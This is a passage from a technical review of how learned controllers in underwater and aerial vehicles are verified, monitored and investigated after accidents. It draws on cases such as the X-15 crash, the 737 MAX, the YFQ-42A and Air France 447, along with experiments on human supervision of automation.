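Because sea trials are so short, researchers have also tried to prove properties of these controllers. In *Case Study*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues examined a network that steers a 2-metre vehicle around obstacles. The network is part of the outer loop and takes in the distance to the obstacle and how close the vehicle will pass. Its outputs become a heading change and a speed, which a conventional controller carries out. The researchers wanted to show that the vehicle would never come within 2 metres of the centre of a 1-metre box.

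The full simulator was too complicated to analyse, so the researchers simplified everything around the learned controller. They replaced the sonar with a second network, the formula that scales the commands with a third, and the vehicle and its conventional controller with a set of linear equations. They then ran a reachability analysis on the simplified model, second by second.

| Scenario | Result |
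|---|---|
| Course already misses the box | Safe; past the box after 24 seconds |
| Course aimed at the middle of the box | Safe; past the box after 30 seconds |
| Box only 17 metres ahead | Inconclusive; the calculated area touches the danger zone after 11 seconds |
| Box further away | Safe; at least 12 metres from the centre |

The third case does not show that the vehicle would hit the box, because over-approximation alone could account for the overlap.

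The proofs for the other cases have two limitations. The linear equations strayed from the full simulator by about 0.6 metres on average, a sizeable part of a 2-metre margin, and the proofs do not allow for that error. The starting values varied by only 0.0001 in either direction, so each proof covers little more than a single run. A useful proof would have to start from the hundreds of metres of position error that build up on a long dive, or at least from the errors of a real sonar.

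### The BlueROV2 fault detector and its monitor

Stojcsics and his colleagues, who like Manzanas Lopez were at Vanderbilt University, kept the steering conventional and trained a network to detect damage. They used a simulated BlueROV2, a small craft with six thrusters. Once a second, the network took in the six thruster commands, the six propeller speeds and the commanded change of heading, and chose one of 22 diagnoses: healthy, a fault in the vertical thrusters, or one of five levels of damage to one of the four horizontal thrusters.

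The answer changes how the vehicle steers. If a horizontal thruster has dropped to 60–70% of its normal efficiency, the system turns its partner down to 65% so that the vehicle does not swing round. If efficiency is below 50%, it switches both off. A wrong answer would make it weaken a healthy thruster.

The researchers therefore added a monitor based on conformal prediction, which measures how unusual a new reading is compared with readings whose answers are known. It works like this:

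1. Engineers keep some labelled readings out of the training data, as a calibration set.
2. They give each one a strangeness score. Here the score is the reading's distance from the average reading with the same label, divided by its distance from the nearest average with a different label. A second network measures these distances.
3. In operation, the monitor gives the new reading a score for each possible label and counts how many calibration scores are at least as high.

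In the standard form of the method, the result is

p = (k + 1)/(n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration scores and k is how many of them are at least as strange as the new one. If 1 of 99 scores is at least as strange, p = (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02, and an alarm set at 0.05 sounds.

The 1s in the formula include the new reading in the group. If it comes from the same conditions as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it lands among the five strangest at most 5% of the time. This limits false alarms without any assumption about how the network works, but it does not limit missed faults, because a damaged thruster may produce readings that look ordinary.

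A 5% limit is also loose for a device that checks once a second, because it would permit 180 false alarms an hour. Engineers could set the limit at 0.001 instead, but they would need at least 999 calibration readings, because the smallest possible p from n readings is 1/(n + 1).

Stojcsics and colleagues use a variant of this. They leave out the two ones, which hardly matters with the roughly 20,000 calibration readings that their simulations supplied. They also do not set the alarm on p alone. They calculate the p-value of the network's answer, which they call credibility, and one minus the highest p-value of any other answer, which they call confidence. The system acts on an answer if

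0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence > −0.1

These weights were chosen because they gave the best results on eight test runs. The minus sign oddly lets an answer with no credibility pass if some other answer has a p-value of 0.7, because the total is then −0.09. The rule may work well on average, but it lacks the simple guarantee of the standard method.

In new simulated missions with sharper turns, the network alone was right 84% of the time. The monitor rejected 12.5% of the network's answers, and the published percentages imply that the error rate among the answers the system acted on fell from 16% to about 5.5%. With a damaged thruster, the vehicle failed to finish 27 of 60 missions without correction and 6 of 60 with the detector and monitor. In all six, a rear thruster had lost more than half its efficiency. The system responded within two and a half seconds on average, far faster than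 a supervisor 15 kilometres away could.

The drop from 93% accuracy in development to 84% on the new missions is concerning, though. The researchers shuffled all their readings before dividing them into training and calibration sets, so a calibration reading could come from one second after a training reading in the same simulated dive. The calibration set therefore resembles the training data more closely than a new dive will, and the conformal guarantee holds only if new readings resemble the calibration set. Keeping each dive entirely in one set would make the test more realistic. When the monitor rejects an answer, the system treats the vehicle as healthy and changes nothing, which is sensible during a brief glitch but bad if the vehicle has a kind of damage that the training never included.

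### Weighting failures by how often conditions occur

A monitor judges one reading at a time. To estimate how often a learned part will fail over a whole mission, an engineer also has to know which conditions the vehicle will meet. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build this into a reliability model that they developed at the University of Liverpool with British defence scientists. The central formula is

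λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ

where λ is the overall probability of a wrong answer, each λᵢ is the probability in one set of conditions, and each wᵢ is how often those conditions occur. The list of weights is the operational profile.

Suppose a network recognises objects in camera images, with these made-up failure rates:

| Condition | Failure probability | Share of images offshore | Share of images in a harbour |
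|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 0.1% | 90% | 30% |
| Murky water | 2% | 9% | 60% |
| Lamp glare on silt | 20% | 1% | 10% |
| Overall failure probability | | 0.47% | 3.23% |

The same frozen network fails about seven times as often in the harbour as offshore. Offshore, the rarest condition contributes more failures than either of the other two, so an engineer who left it out of the tests would miss the largest single source of risk.

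The Liverpool method divides the possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell should get the same answer, which makes them far narrower than a category such as "murky water". The engineer estimates how often inputs will fall in each cell during operation, tests the network on random variations within the cell, and adds up the results, weighted by those frequencies. In a practice problem with two inputs and 62,500 cells, an ordinary test gave an error rate of 1.8%, while the Liverpool method gave 0.49%.

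The published upper limit for that example, at 97.5% confidence, is 0.4899%, barely higher than the estimate of 0.4891%. That gap seems too small. If the figure in the column headed "variance" is a variance, the researchers' own formula gives an upper limit of about 0.88%. The published limit matches the formula only if the figure is a standard deviation. The weighting idea is valid in either case, but a safety argument would depend on the upper limit.

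The set of possible camera images divides into too many cells to count. The researchers therefore use another network to compress each image from nearly 200,000 numbers to eight, estimate the operational profile from those eight, and test only a sample of cells. They applied this method to a simulated BlueROV2 that inspects underwater equipment. The learned part recognises six objects, including a pipe, a gas tank and the docking cage, while a conventional controller drives the thrusters. A hazard analysis linked recognition errors to erratic navigation, collisions and failed inspections.

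The model covers only whether the network classifies an object correctly, not whether it locates the object correctly, detects it in time or keeps track of it. In an earlier version of the work, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, the network scored 0.91 for the docking cage on a test that accepts a roughly placed outline. It scored only 0.34 on a stricter test of the outline's position, which is the kind of accuracy a vehicle needs when it is about to enter the cage.

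Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the data represent real operation, whereas developers usually collect similar numbers of each object so that the network learns them all. Where a cell contains no labelled data, the method also assumes that the network's majority answer is correct, which hides any region where the network is usually wrong. As a safety target, they proposed the performance of human divers and remote operators, but they found that hardly anyone had collected figures on it. Their most practical recommendation is that the industry start collecting them.

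### Autosub2 and the estimation of losses

Conventional underwater vehicles have been going missing for decades, and their record gives the best idea of what a learned controller would face. Autosub2, a British research vehicle with no learned controller, disappeared under the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica in February 2005. The inquiry could not establish a definite cause because the vehicle and its logs were under the ice. It considered an unintended abort or a loss of power most likely, and thought the fault probably dated from manufacture or assembly. In open water, a ship might have been able to recover the vehicle from the surface after either failure.

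One loss is too little data for statistics, so for a risk analysis published in 2010, Mario Brito, Gwyn Griffiths and Peter Challenor used 63 faults and incidents from the history of the replacement vehicle, Autosub3. They asked eight specialists how likely each would be to cause a loss if it happened again. The likelihood depends on the surroundings, since a fault that would require a tow home in coastal waters can lead to the loss of the vehicle under an ice shelf.

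They combined these judgements with the distance at which each fault occurred. A simplified version of the calculation is

S = (1 − p₁/n₁) × (1 − p₂/n₂) × …

where S is the probability of surviving to a given distance, p is the judged probability that a fault causes a loss, and n is the number of past missions that had got at least that far. Suppose one fault occurred at 5 kilometres, which 20 missions reached, and another at 30 kilometres, which 10 missions reached. If the specialists put the chance of loss under ice at 2% for the first and 30% for the second, then S = 0.999 × 0.97, or about 97%. If the second fault would be only 1% likely to cause a loss in open water, S there is 99.8%.

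Autosub3 went on to complete six missions under Pine Island Glacier in 2009, covering about 510 kilometres, and came back every time. Six successes alone would be compatible with a 39% chance of loss on each mission, so most of the useful information came from the fault history. But the probabilities based on that history are opinions, and they cover only faults that somebody noticed. If engineers replaced the steering with a learned controller, the old faults in batteries and connectors would still count, but the new steering would have no fault history. Engineers might also never log an odd manoeuvre by the controller as a fault.

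The American deep-sea vehicle ABE vanished off Chile in 2010, on its 222nd dive. Nereus, a hybrid that could run with or without a cable, broke up nearly 10 kilometres down in the Kermadec Trench in 2014. In both cases the operators suspected that a hollow sphere had imploded under pressure. Ran, a Swedish research vehicle, failed to return from beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in January 2024, two years after mapping part of the shelf's underside. Better steering would not have saved a vehicle from an implosion, and nobody knows whether it would have saved Ran. A learned controller could fail on a dive like Ran's without leaving any evidence.

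### Large uncrewed submarines

Navies are now buying vehicles that will spend days or weeks in these conditions. In September 2025 Australia ordered a fleet of Ghost Sharks for A$1.7 billion from the defence company Anduril, which sells a closely related vehicle as the Dive-XL. Boeing builds the Orca for the US Navy. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Orca programme was at least three years late and $242 million over its original cost estimate. Britain's Royal Navy has a 12-metre experimental craft called Excalibur.

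In 2025 operators in Australia controlled Excalibur while it was in British waters. This was a useful test of the control software and the satellite link, but remote control this way works only while the vehicle has an antenna above the surface. Once the vehicle dives out of acoustic range, operators can no longer control it.

The makers' main evidence is time and distance at sea. Anduril said in 2024 that a Dive-XL had completed a single 100-hour voyage. By the rule of three, 100 hours without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as one every 33 hours. Boeing has credited Echo Voyager, the Orca's predecessor, with nearly 10,000 hours at sea. Even if there had been no serious failures in that time, the rate could be as high as about one every 3,300 hours, which would mean a 19% chance of failure on a 30-day patrol.

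Even that calculation is generous, because hours at sea can include time on the surface or beside a support ship, and several years of testing will normally cover many versions of the software. The headline totals omit how many dives ended early, how often people stepped in and which faults recurred, the records that made the Autosub3 analysis possible. They also omit whether any part of the steering was learned. A navy can demand the fault log as a condition of purchase, but outsiders have only the totals.

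## What accident investigations have found

Accident investigators can learn how a vehicle failed by working backwards from the event through wreckage, recordings and witness accounts. Totals of hours and miles show, at best, how often a vehicle fails. The accidents below all involved automatic control or the way people used it.

| Date | Vehicle | Harm | Who investigated | Stated cause | Type of control |
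|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 1967 | X-15 rocket plane | Pilot died | US Air Force and NASA; NASA again in 2014 | Electrical fault in an experiment, loss of control, then violent oscillation | Adaptive, not trained |
| 29 October 2018 | Boeing 737 MAX, Lion Air 610 | 189 died | Indonesia | One false sensor reading repeatedly triggered nose-down commands; also design, maintenance and crew factors | Conventional |
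| 10 March 2019 | Boeing 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines 302 | 157 died | Ethiopia | One false sensor reading repeatedly triggered nose-down commands | Conventional |
| Mid-2025 | US Navy drone boats, two incidents | Two boats collided; a support boat capsized | Known from press reports | Software failures and human error | Undisclosed |
| 1 October 2025 | Two Amazon MK30 delivery drones | Both drones damaged | US safety board and FAA | Factual report gives none; both hit a crane | Undisclosed |
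| 6 April 2026 | YFQ-42A uncrewed jet | Aircraft destroyed | Maker and US Air Force | Autopilot miscalculated weight and centre of gravity | Undisclosed |

Investigators did not name a learned controller as a cause of any of these accidents. The closest case is the X-15, whose controller changed its own settings in flight, but it followed a fixed rule and was not trained.

### The X-15's self-adjusting gains

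The X-15 flew from dense air to the edge of space at up to six times the speed of sound. A tail movement that had a large effect at low altitude did almost nothing at the top of the climb. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third had the MH-96, an adaptive system that adjusted three gains in flight, one each for pitch, roll and yaw.

According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the X-15's system raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The gain at which this oscillation starts is called the critical gain. Staying near it let the system give the pilot much the same response at any altitude without measuring air conditions.

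The submarine with late depth readings had a critical value too. It swung steadily when the correction k was 1, and a larger k made the swings grow. In an aircraft, k depends on the air as well as the computer:

k = G × E

Here G is the gain and E is the effect of the control surfaces. Suppose E is 0.05 at high altitude, so the system raises G to its maximum of 10. Then k is 0.5, which is stable. As the aircraft descends, E rises to 0.2, and k rises to 2 unless the system cuts G. The system must reduce G to below 5 before the swings build up, to bring k back under the critical value of 1.

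On the X-15, the gain often fell late because play in the mechanical linkages hid the small oscillations that the system needed to detect. The gain therefore stayed at its maximum as the air grew denser. NASA's engineers discovered this on the ground when they connected the real electronics to a full-size mock-up of the controls. They reduced the resulting shaking, but in flight the gain still drifted above and below its critical value.

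The X-15's tail surfaces could also move no faster than 26 degrees a second. Swinging a surface smoothly by 10 degrees each way once a second requires a peak speed of 2π × 10, or about 63 degrees a second. A surface that cannot keep up lags behind its commands, and the lag destabilises the aircraft just as a late sensor reading does. The same two surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave no capacity for roll control. NASA reports two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

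### Flight 3-65

Major Michael Adams was flying the adaptive X-15 on its 65th flight when he lost control. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence:

- 10:30:07: The X-15 dropped from its carrier aircraft at 45,000 feet.
- 10:31:07: A motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing, which disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes.
- 10:31:28: Adams reported computer and instrument warning lights.
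- 10:31:40: He began rocking the wings for an experiment, banked further than planned, and the nose started drifting to the right.
- 10:33:05: He took direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air, but apparently forgot to switch off the MH-96.
- 10:34:01: He reported a spin.
- 10:34:30: The aircraft came out of the spin upside down, in a 45-degree dive.
- 10:34:37: The MH-96 began driving the tail surfaces back and forth at full speed.
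- 10:34:54: The aircraft started to break up.

Ground control had told Adams that he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin.

NASA's account of similar incidents explains why the gain did not fall in the final dive. Large, slow signals overloaded the electronics and hid the faster oscillation that the gain changer was supposed to detect. The gain therefore rose past its critical value. Once the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could, the oscillation sustained itself.

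Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented it. But they trace the start of the accident to the arcing motor. Managers had not required environmental tests for experiments they did not consider critical to flight. Ground control had clear signs of trouble and could very likely have saved the flight by aborting the mission.

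### Later reconstructions of the X-15 crash

The original accident board put more weight on Adams himself, concluding that he had been distracted, had misread an instrument that worked in two modes, and might have had vertigo. NASA reopened the case decades later. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only loss of a crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) emphasises the electrical, control and instrument failures that shaped the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams's flying during the climb or the experiments.

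A 2008 simulation shows how difficult it is to reconstruct such a crash without recordings. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky had no flight data and worked from the radio transcript. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, spun and began to oscillate, as the real one had. Unlike the real aircraft, it did not roll too far, and it never came out of the spin.

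The match shows that such a fault could have caused the crash, but a different fault might have produced a similar path. Dydek and colleagues then gave the simulated X-15 a modern adaptive controller, which recovered from the same fault. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with modern controllers. That claim goes well beyond their evidence, because they tested one assumed fault in a model they thought had probably become inaccurate during the dive.

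### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The software in the two 737 MAX crashes was conventional and did what its designers had specified. Boeing had fitted the aircraft with larger engines, further forward, which tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added a function called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable part of the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds when the angle was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switches.

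The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the Lion Air jet, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Mechanics had installed it the day before the crash. Its false readings triggered MCAS on the next flight, but the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The following morning, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control.

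On the Ethiopian jet, one sensor showed about 75 degrees while the other showed about 15. The pilots cut power to the stabiliser motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but could not turn the stabiliser by hand at such high speed. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false reading, while American investigators thought a bird had probably struck the sensor.

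Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and correct it within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the stall warning or the speed and altitude alerts that the same reading set off in the real aircraft.

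Because of that assumption, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor, since no single failure may have a catastrophic effect. The crashes also led to prosecutions. The technical correction was fairly simple. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

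A learned controller that relied on the same sensor could make the same mistake. A simulator test of the pilots would also be no more realistic if a network had given the wrong command.

### The YFQ-42A's centre of gravity

General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A, one of the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft. In its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), the company reported that one had crashed after taking off from a company airport in the California desert, and that it was too early to discuss the cause. Six weeks later, in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), it attributed the loss to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, a joint review with the Air Force reached this conclusion. Defense One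 (2026) reports that engineers had fixed the software and that ground tests continued while the aircraft was not flying.

An example with made-up figures shows how such an error can cause a crash. An aircraft weighs 4 tonnes, and its centre of gravity is 10 centimetres further back than the autopilot calculates. Its weight is about 39,000 newtons, so the error adds a nose-up turning effect of

39,000 × 0.1 = 3,900 newton-metres

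A tail 4 metres behind the centre of gravity has to supply nearly 1,000 newtons of extra lift to cancel a nose-up moment of nearly 4,000 newton-metres. The lift from a given tail angle grows with the square of the speed, so the tail has to move about twice as far at 70 metres a second as at 100. The autopilot may therefore be unable to correct an error just after take-off that it could correct at cruising speed.

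The error also makes the aircraft less stable. Suppose a gust raises the nose, and the extra lift acts 20 centimetres behind the calculated centre of gravity, which pushes the nose back down. If the true centre is 10 centimetres behind the calculated one, this restoring effect is half as strong. If it is 25 centimetres behind, the extra lift acts in front of the true centre and pushes the nose up further.

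The General Atomics announcement does not give the size or direction of the error, or say whether it came from a wrong formula, a wrong entry or a false fuel reading. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) reports that the fault was in a new high-performance autopilot that the company had designed for this aircraft. Calculating a centre of gravity normally takes only arithmetic, which suggests conventional software, but the announcement does not make clear whether any part of the autopilot was trained.

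The same error could cause a learned controller to fail. If engineers had trained it with the centre of gravity varying by up to 5 centimetres, an error of 10 centimetres would be outside the range it was trained on, however well the controller had performed before.

### Two drones and one crane

Much more information is public about the Arizona accident than about the YFQ-42A crash. The independent website NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces the safety board's factual report on the first drone. The report presents the evidence but does not give a probable cause.

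Amazon's ground crews checked the area for obstructions twice a day. On 1 October 2025, they made the morning check at about 06:58 and found none. A mobile crane was already at a nearby site, but its crew did not raise it until between 07:30 and 08:00. The crane reached 197 feet, and the planned route was at about 200 feet. The next check was due around midday, so for about four hours the procedure gave Amazon no way to discover the raised crane.

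The first drone hit the crane at 09:49. The crane operator stopped work and was examining the damage when a second one hit, at about 09:58 according to the narrative reproduced by the blog Adam Report (2025). If the second drone flew the same route at the same speed, it took off more than seven minutes after the first crash. A rule that stopped all departures once contact with a drone was lost could have prevented the second collision.

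The flight data show that the first drone had left the delivery centre only 99 seconds before the collision, although Gizmodo reported that the drones were returning to the warehouse. The crane operator estimated that the drones hit at a height of 150 to 165 feet, but the first drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet. The recording stopped about 150 feet short of the crane, roughly two seconds before impact. Either the estimate was wrong or the drone descended in those two seconds, the last in which any obstacle detector on board could have reacted. The narrative does not cover what the drone's sensors detected.

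*NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that the agencies announced their investigations the day after the crashes. Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the same day as the announcement, completed its own review and planned to resume the next day.

### Drone boats off California

Reuters reported in August 2025 that two drone boats had collided in a US Navy test off California. One stalled, and the other ran into its side and passed over its deck into the water. In a separate incident, a drone boat accelerated unexpectedly while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters attributed the Navy's problems to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. The incidents provide little evidence about submerged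 vessels, because these were surface boats that crews could watch and reach. But like the YFQ-42A case, they show that a vehicle can fail because of software outside its decision-making system.

### Recording a learned controller

If a learned controller were involved in a crash, investigators would need records of the network's inputs and which version was running, in addition to the ordinary recordings of speed, height and control-surface positions.

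| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Every input to the network, with its time | Did a sensor give a false reading? |
| The network's outputs and the movements that followed | Did the hardware carry out the commands? |
| The exact weights, software and processor | Is the investigator replaying the same controller? |
| The monitor's calculations, alarms and takeovers | Did the monitor detect the danger, and did it act in time? |
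| Training data, scoring formula and simulator version | Had the training covered this situation? |

For a small controller, the first two records take up little space. The steering network with twelve inputs and four outputs has 16 numbers to record per step. At four bytes each and 50 steps a second, that is 3,200 bytes a second, or 288 megabytes over the 25 hours that an airliner's flight data recorder must cover. But recorders normally sample each quantity only a few times a second or less, so they could miss a false reading that lasted one or two of the network's steps.

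Camera images take up far more space. Even small colour pictures, 256 pixels square, fill 21 gigabytes an hour at 30 pictures a second. A recorder that keeps only the last few minutes at full quality and overwrites the rest can lose the cause of an accident, which may lie much earlier. On the X-15, the arcing started more than three and a half minutes before the aircraft broke up.

With a frozen controller, the developer can store one copy of the weights on the ground. An adaptive controller's weights may have changed by the time of a crash, so the vehicle has to save them as it goes. A snapshot of the steering network's 5,252 weights takes up 21 kilobytes, and saving one every second would take 76 megabytes an hour. NASA recorded the MH-96's changing gains for the same reason, but in one of the earlier losses of control, the aircraft rolled and pitched faster than the recorders could register.

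The recorder also has to survive and be found. Search teams took nearly two years to recover the recorders of Air France 447 from the Atlantic, and Autosub2's logs are still under the ice. An uncrewed submarine could release a floating recorder when it fails, but in wartime the recorder might give away the submarine's position.

### Replaying the event

With these records, investigators can feed the recorded inputs to the same network, running on the same software and processor, and compare its outputs with those from the accident. If the outputs match, they can change one input at a time to see which inputs affected the outputs.

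Suppose an underwater survey vehicle with a learned outer loop dives into a sloping seabed. The replay reproduces the dive command. When the investigators reduce the recorded distance to the seabed from 12 metres to 10, the network commands a climb instead. Changing the speed makes no difference. The investigators now know which reading the command depended on, but not why training led the network to command a dive at 12 metres. The simulator might have contained only flat seabeds, or the scoring formula might have rewarded fast progress too heavily. Either mistake could produce the same replay, but they need different corrections.

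Engineers could distinguish between them by training new controllers with sloping seabeds and leaving everything else unchanged. They would have to train several controllers each way, from different random starting points. If 7 of 10 controllers trained on flat seabeds dive into the slope, compared with 2 of 10 trained on sloping ones, the flat seabeds are a plausible cause. But a difference this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if the slopes had no effect. Investigators of the 737 MAX did not need such an experiment, because they could read the rule that MCAS followed and the engineering records behind it.

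A replay with fixed inputs also cannot show whether another command would have saved the vehicle. To find that out, investigators have to simulate how the vehicle would have moved, and the further the simulated path departs from the recorded one, the more the result depends on the model. Dydek and colleagues faced this problem with the X-15.

### Applying these cases to learned controllers

These inquiries are valuable mainly because they uncovered combinations of conditions that nobody had tested. A proof about the MH-96's gains would not have included a motor arcing in a wingtip experiment, and more flight hours for Amazon's drones would have revealed the gap between two checks only if someone had raised a crane during that gap. Engineers can now add such cases to simulations and hazard analyses for any controller, learned or not.

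The cases reveal little about how often accidents happen. The adaptive X-15 flew 64 times without a loss before the flight that destroyed it. By the rule of three, its loss rate could still have been nearly 5% per flight, and the crash raised that upper limit to about 7%. Six accidents chosen for their relevance cannot give a failure rate for learned controllers. Because so few of these controllers are in service, their absence from the stated causes is weak evidence that they are safe.

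Much of the useful evidence is also private. The public can follow a delivery drone's last flight second by second, but the only public explanation for the loss of a fighter prototype is one sentence from an inquiry in which the manufacturer took part. That explanation may still be correct, and the Air Force keeps its safety investigations confidential partly so that witnesses will speak freely. But other developers cannot check whether their own autopilots have the same fault if they do not know where the wrong value came from.

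The lessons about sensors, untested equipment and assumptions about pilots apply directly to learned controllers, but the repairs may not. Boeing could change MCAS to compare two sensors and trace which other functions the change affected. Engineers can add a similar check outside a neural network, but if the fault lies in the weights, they have to retrain the network, which may change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the accident.

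## Experiments on human supervision

When designers of learned controllers rely on a person to catch what tests and monitors miss, they make assumptions like those Boeing made about 737 MAX pilots. Psychologists have studied such assumptions for decades, mostly with conventional automation. Their results matter for learned controllers too, because the supervisor still has to stay alert while watching a system that nearly always works.

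### Approving, watching and losing contact

A person "in the loop" approves each action before the vehicle takes it. A person "on the loop" watches while the vehicle acts and can intervene. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* describes a fighter pilot controlling a drone this way in a 2025 demonstration. In a third arrangement, common under water, a person sets the task and then has no contact with the vehicle until it surfaces.

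| Person's role | Crewed jet | Drone fleet | Submerged vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Possible for a route or a weapon release, too slow for control surfaces | Possible for a few slow decisions, while the radio link works | Possible only within acoustic range, for decisions that can wait |
| Watches and can intervene | Possible, with a pilot aboard | Possible for a limited number of drones | Possible only for slow hazards, because messages arrive late |
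| Sets the task, then loses contact | Does not arise while a pilot is aboard and conscious | Happens when an enemy jams the link | The normal case on a long dive |

One person can have several roles at once. A pilot might approve each weapon release and watch the manoeuvres, but have no say in elevator commands that a network sends 50 times a second.

Roles can also change during a mission. The YFQ-44A, one of the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, made its first flights with an operator on the loop, according to *YFQ-44A collaborative combat aircraft begins flight testing* (Taylor, 2025). In October 2026, a US carrier strike group deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel for the first time. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* points out that such vessels may lose the ship that controls them. Designers therefore have to decide in advance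 what a supervised vehicle does if it loses its supervisor.

### Missed failures

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known experiment on complacency, the tendency to check automation too little. Volunteers steered a cursor and managed a simulated aircraft's fuel while an automatic system corrected faults on the engine gauges. They also had to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

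People caught about 33% of the faults the automation missed when its reliability was constant, compared with 82% when its reliability varied. They did much better when they had only the gauges to watch, so the faults were visible, but people with other work to do had stopped looking for them.

Even at its most reliable, the automation missed one fault in eight. A controller fit for service would fail far less often, so its supervisor would have even less reason to check it. Molloy and Parasuraman later tested people with a single failure per session and found they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

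A short calculation shows how much protection a supervisor can add. Suppose a network gives a potentially fatal command once in 1,000 hours:

| Share of dangerous commands the supervisor catches in time | Uncaught commands |
|---|---|
| 33% | One in about 1,500 hours |
| 82% | One in about 5,600 hours |
| 99% | One in 100,000 hours |

The first two rates come from volunteers doing a desktop task, so they only illustrate how trained pilots might perform. But even with the 99% supervisor, the remaining rate is 10,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures in an airliner.

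### Time to regain control

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to take over, and the most detailed measurements of how long that takes come from driving simulators. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control of an automated car at motorway speed, with no emergency and no deadline. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and those who had been reading were slower and less consistent.

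Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over from an automated system. Pilots have more training than drivers, but they also have more to work out, including height, speed, attitude and which automatic functions are still on.

In the earlier example of a dive at 100 metres a second, a backup that started pulling up after one second needed 225 metres of height. A pilot who took 5 seconds would need 625 metres, and one who took 25.7 seconds would need nearly 2,700. A survey vehicle moving at 1.5 metres a second covers only about 39 metres in 25.7 seconds, so an operator in contact with it could often intervene in time.

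### Air France 447

The loss of Air France 447 on 1 June 2009 shows that a crew can have enough time to recover and still fail. The Airbus A330, with 228 people aboard, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic on conventional automation. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings no longer agreed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

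French investigators reconstructed what followed from the recorders:

- At the disconnection, one of the two co-pilots took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed.
- After 46 seconds, a stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds.
- After about a minute and a half, the captain returned from his rest break.
- After 4 minutes and 23 seconds, the aircraft hit the sea, still stalled. Everyone aboard died.

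Valid speed readings returned within about a minute of the disconnection. The investigators concluded that the crew never recognised the stall. The co-pilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

The warning may have added to the confusion. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that triggered it, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could therefore restart the warning.

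Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so surprise does not always lead to disaster. But the automation had handed control to the pilots at a difficult moment, when the instruments disagreed. A learned controller that disconnects whenever its inputs fall outside its training range would do the same, leaving the pilot to fly in the conditions its engineers had covered least.

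### Explanations, alerts and training

An explanation can help a supervisor spot a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice as they judged reviews and answered test questions. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct. The participants had much more time to consider an explanation than a pilot in a dogfight would.

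Telling people how reliable the automation is at each moment has worked better. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave 30 instructor pilots a simulated aid for dealing with ice on the wings or tail. Some knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others saw its confidence level change during the flight. Those who saw the changes stalled less often and were more willing to reverse a wrong response.

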